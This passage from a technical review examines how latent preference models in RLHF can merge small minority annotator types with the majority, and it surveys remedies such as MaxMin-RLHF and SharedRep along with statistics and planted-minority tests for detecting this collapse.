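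Ordinary k-means could find the 90/10 split, but it might prefer a different one. Suppose annotators also divide evenly into two writing styles, independently of their type. Let s be the distance between the two styles in the encoder's space, and D the distance between the majority and the minority in a perpendicular direction. With two clusters, k-means splits by type only if

$$p(1-p)\,D^2 > \tfrac14 s^2$$

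At a 50/50 split, the types need to be further apart than the styles. With a 10% minority, the types need to be 1.7 times as far apart as at a 50/50 split, and with a 1% minority, 5 times. *The challenge of realistic music generation* (2018) notes that the training algorithms for k-means and Gaussian mixtures can have problems similar to codebook collapse, so replacing a codebook with a clustering step doesn't remove the difficulty.

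### Training for the worst-off group

The best-known method for giving small groups more weight comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They start with a proof that a single-reward model can't serve diverse groups. Let η be a group's share of the population and ε a measure of how far its choice probabilities differ from those of other groups. Then the reward the group loses, compared with a policy trained for it alone, satisfies

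$$\text{loss} \ge C\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where C doesn't depend on the group's size. The bound is less sensitive to size than one might expect. The factor 1 − η is 0.5 for half the population and 0.99 for a 1% minority, so shrinking the group to almost nothing at most doubles it. How much the group differs from others matters more.

Their remedy has two stages. The first is EM with hard assignment, so each cluster's reward model trains only on the annotators whose choices it predicts best. The second stage trains one policy for everybody:

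$$\max_\pi \;\min_u \;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}$$

Each round of training finds the cluster u with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that reward. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the MaxMin policy wrote positive, short ones. Chakraborty and colleagues then used Tulu2, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating two groups of users. Accuracy below is the percentage of choices that a single-reward model predicted correctly. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, preferred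 the trained model to the original.

| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin | n/a | n/a | 57.5 | 60.0 |

Accuracy on the minority's preferences fell below chance even when the minority was as large as a third. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted MaxMin's mixture to two groups of equal size and gave it the correct number of clusters. Because the groups were equal, MaxMin's 60% is more fairly compared with the 1:1 row, where the gain is 8 points, than with the 45% at 10:1, where it is 15. On two other pairs of groups, the gains were 2 and 3 points. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a single win rate has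 a standard error of about 7 points.

EM sorted every user correctly after four rounds. That is good evidence that it can separate two equal groups with distinct tastes, but it doesn't show that it would find a group that makes up only 5% of users.

### When the mixture never found the group

Like Chidambaram and colleagues' regret-based method, MaxMin can't protect a group that EM has merged with the majority. Suppose majority annotators value response A at 1 and response B at −1, and a 10% minority has the opposite values. Suppose also that EM has split people by writing style, so each cluster is still 10% minority. Both reward models then score A above B, and the policy that maximises the smaller of the two rewards always produces A. The minority gets −1, but the algorithm's measure shows neither cluster as badly off.

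If EM had found the minority instead, the best policy (ignoring the penalty) would produce A and B equally often, and both groups would get 0. In this example, MaxMin therefore helps the minority only if EM finds that group.

The rule can also pick out the wrong group even when the clusters are right. Pairwise choices determine only the gaps between a group's rewards, so adding 5 to all of one group's rewards changes no prediction but can change which group appears worst off. Developers have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and the choices alone don't determine which scale to use.

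Several methods avoid the clustering problem by assuming that developers know each annotator's group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adds the group to the model's input and adapts DPO to minimise the worst group's loss. It improved results for the worst-performing groups in tests that included real-world data. This is useful when the groups are countries or professions, but it can't be applied directly to preference types because they are hidden by definition.

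### Later versions

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different minority shares and found that MaxMin needed a minority of about 20% before it approached parity with the majority. Below that, the minority's reward model had too little data. Their alternative splits each group's reward into a matrix of features that all groups share and a short list of weights for each group:

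$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

Everyone's choices help to learn B. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, N, whereas MaxMin's bound shrinks with the size of the group, N_u. The first bound can't be literally right, because the weights w_u still depend on each group's own choices, and the bound would guarantee an accurate reward even for a group with one annotator. Sharing features should still help, since there are far fewer weights to learn than features.

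The next table gives the minority's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. In the film-review task, both groups liked short reviews, but the minority also wanted positive ones. In the maths task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority mostly wanted brevity and the minority mostly wanted detailed reasoning.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
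|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | n/a | n/a | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True reward known | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

SharedRep did better for small minorities on both tasks. On maths it did worse for minorities of 15% or more, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own loses more from sharing features with people who want the opposite style. These experiments are among the few to include minorities as small as 1%, and they suggest that a very small group can benefit a great deal from the majority's data. But Mukherjee and colleagues assumed that every annotator's group was known, so they did not test whether a latent variable would identify the group.

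In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 annotators who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, used k-means clustering to look for these groups, and trained a separate reward model for each cluster. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. They call two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 members. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), even though the groups preferred answers of different lengths and length was one of the clustering features. With about 80 test comparisons per group, the accuracy gain is convincing, but the narrower gap could be due to chance.

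Other work replaces the strict minimum with weights that adapt during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) studied groups whose data stay on separate machines, and raised the weight of any group that earlier rounds had served badly. This improved the worst group's score compared with a plain average, with similar or better fairness. However, the fairness index measures only whether groups receive similar rewards, so a high score does not mean the groups are served well. A model with no preference training already scored between 0.83 and 0.98 out of 1, while serving the groups less well. *APPA* (2026), which also uses adaptive weights, reports the lowest group score alongside the average. The lowest score is more informative than the fairness index, but it covers only the groups in the training set.

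### Better data instead of heavier weights

Giving a minority's choices extra weight adds no information about the group. If ten people made 80 choices between them, counting each choice nine times still leaves only 80 choices, with the same mistakes. Recruiting more people from the group does add information. In the earlier worked case with 10% noise, raising a minority's share from 5% to 20% increased the gain from a separate code almost fivefold. But it is hard to know whom to recruit, because age or nationality may be a poor guide to a preference type.

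Developers can ask each annotator for more choices, or for rankings of three or more responses, without knowing that any particular minority exists. This is the only kind of remedy in the table that addresses the cause of merging. It requires records of who made each choice, because of the limits of anonymous data that Shirali and colleagues proved. Nobody appears to have tested it by training the same latent preference model on more and more choices per person and checking when a rare type gets its own code.

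### What the remedies cost

Upweighting rare choices amplifies mistakes. In the earlier example with a 5% minority and 10% errors, B gets 14% of the choices, about two thirds of them by mistake. Counting every choice of B six times would make A and B look almost equally popular, mostly because of the errors. PrefMoE also gives rare preferences extra weight, and this barely reduced its collapse score, which is another reason not to expect much from reweighting alone.

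Training for the worst-off group is also vulnerable to noise. A cluster of people who clicked at random would have a nearly flat reward model. If developers centre each group's rewards at zero, that cluster's reward stays near zero whatever the policy does. It may therefore remain the "worst-off" group while every real group scores above zero, and training would keep optimising for it.

How much the majority loses depends on how directly the groups' preferences conflict. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, where a review could easily be both positive and short, the majority lost little or nothing. In the example with responses A and B, protecting the minority lowers the majority's reward from 1 to 0 and the population's average from 0.8 to 0. This loss comes from using one policy for everybody. A model that recognised each user's type could give A to one group and B to the other,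 so preventing the latent variable from collapsing is worthwhile even if a shared policy can be made fairer.

The remedies also take more compute. *MPO* (2025) points out that MaxMin-RLHF needs several reward models and further reinforcement learning, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

Finally, a remedy that works gives the minority its own label, which creates a privacy risk. A code held by 1% of users reveals more about each of them than a code held by half, because it separates them from almost everyone else. Discarding the original text doesn't remove this risk. In CURP's news data, 1,059 items shared a pair of codes, and 99.2% of them were about Donald Trump's travel ban, so anyone who could read a user's codes could learn about that person's political interests. CURP's design could reduce the risk by keeping the codebook on the user's device. But the remedy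 that best addresses merging, a longer record of each person's choices, also makes the inferred type more accurate and therefore more sensitive.

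## How could collapse be detected during alignment training?

The clearest sign of a lost minority would be a group of annotators whose disputed choices the model keeps predicting wrongly, while a model given their true type predicts them correctly. Developers can look for this only if they know who belongs to the group. They can compute the standard collapse statistics without knowing this, and doing so at every checkpoint takes little computation. Those statistics can show that a latent variable or a codebook is unused, but not that a minority type has the same code as the majority.

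### What average accuracy misses

If 5% of annotators differ from the majority on 20% of pairs, a model that merges them with the majority loses at most one percentage point of average accuracy (0.05 × 0.20). This loss is smaller than the margin of error for EpiPersona's accuracy on PRISM.

The drop could be even smaller, because merging can help the majority. If the separate codes had put 5% of majority annotators in the minority's code by mistake, the model would have been getting those people's disputed choices wrong. Merging the types would correct these errors and add 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, to average accuracy. The net drop would then be only 0.05 percentage points, even though the minority had lost its code.

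### Is the latent variable in use?

The most common statistic for a continuous latent variable is the share of active units:

$$\text{AU} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{u=1}^{d} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{Var}_h\big(\mu_u(D_h)\big) > \delta\big]$$

Here μ_u(D_h) is the encoder's mean for dimension u given annotator h's choices, and d is the number of dimensions. *Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) uses the usual threshold, δ = 0.01, while Kim and Kim used 0.005.

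The exact threshold seldom matters in image models. Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, trained 180 autoencoders and compared the variance rule with a test based on the entropy of each dimension's mean. In the 96 models whose dimensions split clearly into active and collapsed ones, the two tests classified only 52 of about 5,900 dimensions differently. The active and collapsed dimensions were so far apart that almost any threshold would have separated them the same way.

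The usual variance rule could miss a rare preference type. If a dimension has the value a for a minority with share p and 0 for everyone else, its variance is p(1 − p)a². For a 1% minority and a = 1, which is one standard deviation of the prior, the variance is 0.0099. Under the usual rule, this dimension would count as inactive, even though it separates the minority perfectly. The entropy test isn't a safe substitute, because a dimension with two narrow peaks can have low entropy despite a large variance, as Clapham and colleagues point out.

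Active dimensions can also be useless, as they were for Variational Preference Learning with two preference types. Clapham and colleagues found that collapsed dimensions, conversely, can still contain information. They trained classifiers to identify the object in a picture from an ordinary variational autoencoder's latent variable. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 60.5% when they added the supposedly collapsed dimensions, rescaled to the size of the active ones.

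The encoder's means for the collapsed dimensions contained information that the decoder probably could not use. In the random samples that a decoder receives during training, noise obscured that information, and the collapsed dimensions did no better than chance. So even if a classifier can recover annotators' types from a preference model's means, the decoder may be unable to use them.

The value of the ELBO's information penalty is another standard check. For a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal prior, the penalty for annotator h is

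$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \tfrac12 \sum_{u=1}^{d} \big(\mu_u^2 + \sigma_u^2 - \ln \sigma_u^2 - 1\big)$$

If the KL penalty, which measures how far the encoder's output is from the prior, is close to zero for everyone, the encoder is returning the prior and z contains no information. *Forget-me-not! Contrastive Critics for Mitigating Posterior Collapse* (2022) treats a good ELBO with a KL penalty near zero as a sign of collapse, since the decoder must have achieved it without using z.

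A larger penalty doesn't show that z is informative. If the encoder returns μ = 1 and σ = 1 in one dimension for every annotator, the penalty is 0.5 nats but z distinguishes nobody. *Forget-me-not!* also reports a corrected quantity, the mutual information between the input and z:

$$I_q = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

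where q̄ is the average of the encoder's distributions over all annotators. In the example, both terms are 0.5 and the result is correctly zero.

Even the corrected figure includes everything z encodes about an annotator, including the subjects they were asked about. Identifying whether someone belongs to a 5% minority takes at most 0.20 nats per annotator on average, and at most 0.06 for a 1% minority. A latent variable carrying several nats could omit this information without visibly changing the total. The VQ-VAE's penalty is constant, so it can't be used to detect collapse.

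### Does it affect predictions?

Kim and Kim's comparison with random noise tests whether the decoder uses z. For an annotator with n choices, the average likelihood gap is

$$G_h = \frac1n \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[\ln p\big(y_w^j \succ y_l^j \mid x^j, z_h\big) - \ln p\big(y_w^j \succ y_l^j \mid x^j, z'\big)\Big]$$

where z_h comes from the encoder and z′ from the prior. A gap that stays near zero means the decoder is ignoring z.

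The gap would be more informative if it were measured on choices that the encoder hasn't received, since otherwise z may help merely because it contains the answer. And z′ should come from another annotator, as in the control that Xu and colleagues used for survey answers, rather than from random noise. Noise may be unlike any input the decoder received in training, so it can harm predictions even when all annotators have the same z.

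The average gap has the same weakness as average accuracy. Suppose again that the minority is 5% of annotators, that everyone makes errors on 10% of disputed pairs, and that the decoder has learned both types correctly. Using the wrong type's latent variable lowers the expected log-likelihood of each disputed choice by 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76 nats. For a minority annotator, a random other person's z will nearly always be a majority one, so the gap on the minority's disputed choices is 1.67 nats. Averaged over all choices by all annotators, the gap is only 0.033 nats. Developers should therefore look at the gap for each annotator, which requires no group labels. A few people with very large gaps would suggest that the model has captured an uncommon type.

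Kim and Kim's swap test examines the encoder. Its result is the distance between the encoder's means for the original and the reversed choices:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1d \sum_{u=1}^{d} \big(\mu_u - \mu_{u,\text{swap}}\big)^2}$$

A value of zero means that the encoder's output does not depend on which responses the annotator chose. A high value is less conclusive because, as with the guidance loss, an encoder can respond when obvious choices are reversed and still map all real annotators to the same place.

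A narrower swap would fit the problem better. Developers could reverse a majority annotator's choices only on disputed pairs, which would simulate a plausible minority annotator, and check whether the code changes.

### Why code perplexity can't identify a minority

For a discrete model, code perplexity gives the effective number of codes in use:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

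where p_k is the share of annotators with code k. It adds something to a simple count of used codes. In a synthetic experiment in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, one badly placed codebook had 93% of its codes in use but a perplexity of only 63, while a well-placed one reached 345.

Suppose a model has two codes, used by 90% and 10% of annotators. The perplexity is 1.38 out of a possible 2, whether the small code contains a real minority or a random tenth of the majority. *DES-JEPA* (2026), which encodes sequences of events, similarly notes that its codebook's perplexity of about 500, with 768 codes, shows broad use but not that each code has a unique meaning.

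Low perplexity can be the correct result. A two-code model that perfectly separates a 1% minority has a perplexity of 1.06, while one that splits people at random into equal halves has the maximum of 2.

Other usage statistics don't solve this. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) reports perplexity, the number of active codes and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for codebooks of up to 4,096 codes. One codebook had 512 active codes and a perplexity of 481, and another had 2,389 active codes and a perplexity of 699, yet their Gini coefficients were similar (0.90 and 0.87). Together, the three statistics better describe how evenly a model uses its codes, but none of them depends on who gets which code.

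Quantization error, the squared distance between an encoder's output and its assigned code, is more useful if developers calculate it separately for a group they suspect has collapsed. If the group's outputs are close to each other but far from the code they share with the majority, the encoder still separates the group, but the codebook has merged it with the majority.

### Tests that concern people

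When developers know some annotators' groups, they can measure how much the codes reveal about them. The mutual information between code Z and group G is

$$I(Z;G) = \sum_{k,g} p(k,g)\,\ln\frac{p(k,g)}{p(k)\,p(g)}$$

In the 90/10 example, this is 0.33 nats if the small code contains exactly the minority and zero if it contains a random sample of the population. Perplexity is the same in both cases.

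Small samples inflate the estimate. With 64 equally used codes and 1,500 annotators, a 1% minority has 15 members. Even if the codes were unrelated to the group, chance would produce an estimate of about 0.016 nats, more than a quarter of the 0.056 nats that perfect separation would give. Shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating the estimate each time shows how large a value chance can produce.

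Codes can reveal a group without improving anyone's predictions, so the next test compares each annotator's held-out accuracy under the latent model with their accuracy under a single-reward model:

$$\Delta_h = \text{acc}_h^{\text{latent}} - \text{acc}_h^{\text{single}}$$

If Δ is near zero for everyone, the latent variable isn't helping. If it is positive for most people and negative for a few, those few may be a minority that the model serves worse than before. But with 20 held-out choices, one person's accuracy has a standard error of about 11 points, so some people will, by chance, seem badly served. Splitting each person's held-out choices in two would test whether Δ is negative for the same people in both halves.

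The most direct test is accuracy on disputed pairs for the worst-served group:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_g\; \text{acc}_g(\text{disputed pairs})$$

A merged minority should score far below 50% here. Weighting groups equally, as Imai and colleagues did for education groups, makes small groups count more in the average, but the average can still hide a group that does badly.

Finding the disputed pairs requires several people to judge the same responses. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied labels for hateful posts, notes that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could reflect a real disagreement or one person's misreading. Larger panels are rare. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Even ten randomly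 chosen annotators would include nobody from a 5% minority 60% of the time.

Developers can also train the model again with a different random seed and check whether the same people end up together. The percentage of people who keep their code is a poor measure. If each of two runs puts a random 10% of annotators in the small code, 82% of people will have the same code both times. A better measure is the overlap between the small codes' members, A in one run and B in the other:

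$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

J is about 0.05 for two tenths chosen at random. A high value shows that the code reflects something stable about its members, but that could be their favourite topics rather than their preferences.

### How many comparisons are enough?

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent comparisons is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 300 disputed comparisons and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points. This is small enough to recognise a merged minority, such as the simulated ones in Zhao and colleagues' tests, for whom accuracy was about 31%.

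Collecting those 300 comparisons is the hard part. If the minority disagrees on 20% of pairs, a random sample would need 30,000 held-out comparisons for a 5% minority and 150,000 for a 1% minority. The whole Community Alignment dataset has 233,319. Recruiting extra members of a known group for the test is much cheaper. In experiments on synthetic data, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that uniform sampling performed worst relative to an alternative when the minority was small, the budget for human annotation was small, or the language model made more errors on the minority.

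The comparisons also aren't fully independent when one person makes many of them. If 15 people make 20 choices each and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the standard error rises by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), from 2.9 to 4.9 points. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study of why people prefer some responses to others, clustered its standard errors by rater to allow for this.

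When accuracy is measured for many groups, the lowest result tends to underestimate that group's true accuracy. If a model is 60% accurate for each of 20 groups, and each group supplies 300 comparisons, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 55% on average. Developers should confirm an apparent failure with new data from that group.

### Planting a minority

Real data rarely show who belongs to a minority type, so a developer could add a known minority type to the data and check whether the model recovers it. The design proposed below would withhold minority membership from the model, unlike Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments.

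The test would start with a real preference dataset that records who made each choice. The developer picks a rule that goes against about 20% of the recorded choices, for example "prefer the response that makes a definite recommendation", and randomly selects 1% of annotators as the planted type. The developer keeps these annotators' original questions, so the encoder can't recognise them by topic, but changes their choices to follow the rule, with 10% random errors. The developer repeats this with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, using several random seeds for each.

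Each run also needs a single-reward model and a model given the true type labels. Recovery is the share of the gap between them that the latent model closes on the planted type's disputed held-out choices:

$$R = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{latent}} - \text{acc}_{\text{single}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{labels}} - \text{acc}_{\text{single}}}$$

R is 1 if the latent model does as well as a model given the labels, and 0 if the latent variable adds nothing. The main result would be the minority share below which R usually falls under a chosen level, such as 0.5. The developer can generate thousands of disputed test choices, so the sample-size problem mostly disappears.

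Two controls would help interpret the results. The first reverses the same number of choices at random for the same number of annotators. If these annotators also get their own code, the code marks unusual annotators rather than a shared preference. The second varies the size of the dataset while keeping the number of minority annotators fixed. For example, 150 people make up 10% of 1,500 annotators but 1% of 15,000. If the model recovers the type only in the smaller dataset, the problem is the minority's share rather than a shortage of examples.

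When recovery fails, reversing a majority annotator's choices on the disputed pairs can show where the model loses the type.

| What happens after the reversal | Where the type is probably lost |
|---|---|
| The encoder's output stays the same | Encoder |
| The output moves but the code stays the same | Codebook |
| The code changes but predictions on disputed pairs don't | Decoder |
| Predictions change but the trained policy's responses don't | Policy training |

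### After policy training

The last row of the table requires a test on the finished chatbot, or better, on every checkpoint. The developer gives the policy the same prompts with the minority's code and with the majority's, and measures how often the responses follow the planted rule:

$$B = P(\text{follows the rule} \mid \text{minority code}) - P(\text{follows the rule} \mid \text{majority code})$$

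With 500 responses per code, the standard error of B is at most about 3 points. If B shrinks during training while the reward model's predictions stay accurate, the policy is using the code less and less. Checking that the two codes produce different text isn't enough, because the text may differ only in length or tone.

A small B could also come from the reference model's bias against the responses the minority prefers. A policy trained with the true type labels would show how large B could be.

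Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022), in *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, made this kind of comparison with simulated robots. Their policy received a latent variable describing the current reward function, which weighted three goals. In one case, the encoder used only one of the three latent dimensions, and the policy performed worse than one given the true weights. Adding a layer that expanded each latent dimension into several values closed part of the gap. That part came from how the policy used the latent variable, not from missing information, which is a reason to test the encoder and the policy separately.

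### Minorities nobody has labelled

Most of the tests that concern people need a list of groups, but real preference types aren't listed in advance. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary, that preferences may not form stable groups, and that broad groups can hide differences within them.

Developers can search for an unlabelled type by looking for annotators whose choices the model mispredicts in the same way. Define the error as 1 minus the predicted probability if an annotator chose the first response, and 0 minus that probability otherwise. Suppose the model has merged a 5% minority and predicts the population average on disputed response pairs. Without noise, the error is 0.95 in size for minority annotators and 0.05, with the opposite sign, for everyone else. The product of two annotators' errors on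 the same response pair is then 0.90 if both are in the minority and close to zero otherwise. These products average exactly zero over all pairs of annotators, so developers would have to look for small clusters of annotators whose errors agree repeatedly. This again requires annotators who have judged many of the same response pairs.

No test can detect a preference that people had no chance to express in the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in which values they wanted responses to express. They also sampled responses from 21 language models and found that only 15% of sets of four, the kind annotators usually choose from, contained a response that expressed traditional values. Annotators who wanted such a response would usually have had to choose among responses they disliked about equally, and their choices might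 look like anyone else's. A model trained on these data could pass every test above. Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%, so developers can reduce this problem before training starts.

Planted minorities, by contrast, may be too easy to recognise because, like other simulated annotators, they follow one simple rule. If a model loses such a type at a 5% share, it will probably lose subtler ones too, but even if it recovers the type, it may still miss a real minority of the same size.

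A more realistic version would start with a real group that the model already separates and remove its members at random until the model no longer separates it. Annotators aged 50 or over could be one candidate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* found that they judged the politeness of some messages differently from younger annotators, including messages that ended with a polite closing.

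### What developers publish

Large developers have published several studies of public preferences, but the results mostly describe the public as a whole. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to prompts on sensitive subjects. On average, they agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked the same responses using the company's written rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec.

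OpenAI broke this figure down by section of the Model Spec, but its account doesn't break it down by group of participants. An average of 80% could mean that everyone agreed 80% of the time, or that nine in ten people agreed 85% of the time and the rest agreed 35% of the time. OpenAI described disagreement among participants as important but left it to future research. It released the data, so others may be able to look for such groups.

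*CoVal* used the same participants' written criteria for a good response. One version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria, while the other keeps up to four compatible, highly rated ones per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues say the second version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants. Scores based on the criteria agreed with individual people's choices a little over 60% of the time, but matched about 75% of the comparisons in the crowd's averaged ranking. Averaging removes people's real disagreements as well as their mistakes, so the higher figure doesn't show how well the scores fit individual people.

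*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model Anthropic trained on principles chosen with public input did better on the social bias test BBQ and about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about groups, not whether it predicts what members of those groups prefer.

Meta's work on Community Alignment comes closest to reporting results separately for each preference. Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models towards each of four kinds of values and reported how often each of these models beat the original. But they labelled the values in advance, so the results don't show whether a latent variable would have identified the people who hold those values.

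None of these four publications tests a latent preference model or reports accuracy for a hidden preference type. They don't show what the companies measure internally, and the system cards for newer models may contain more.
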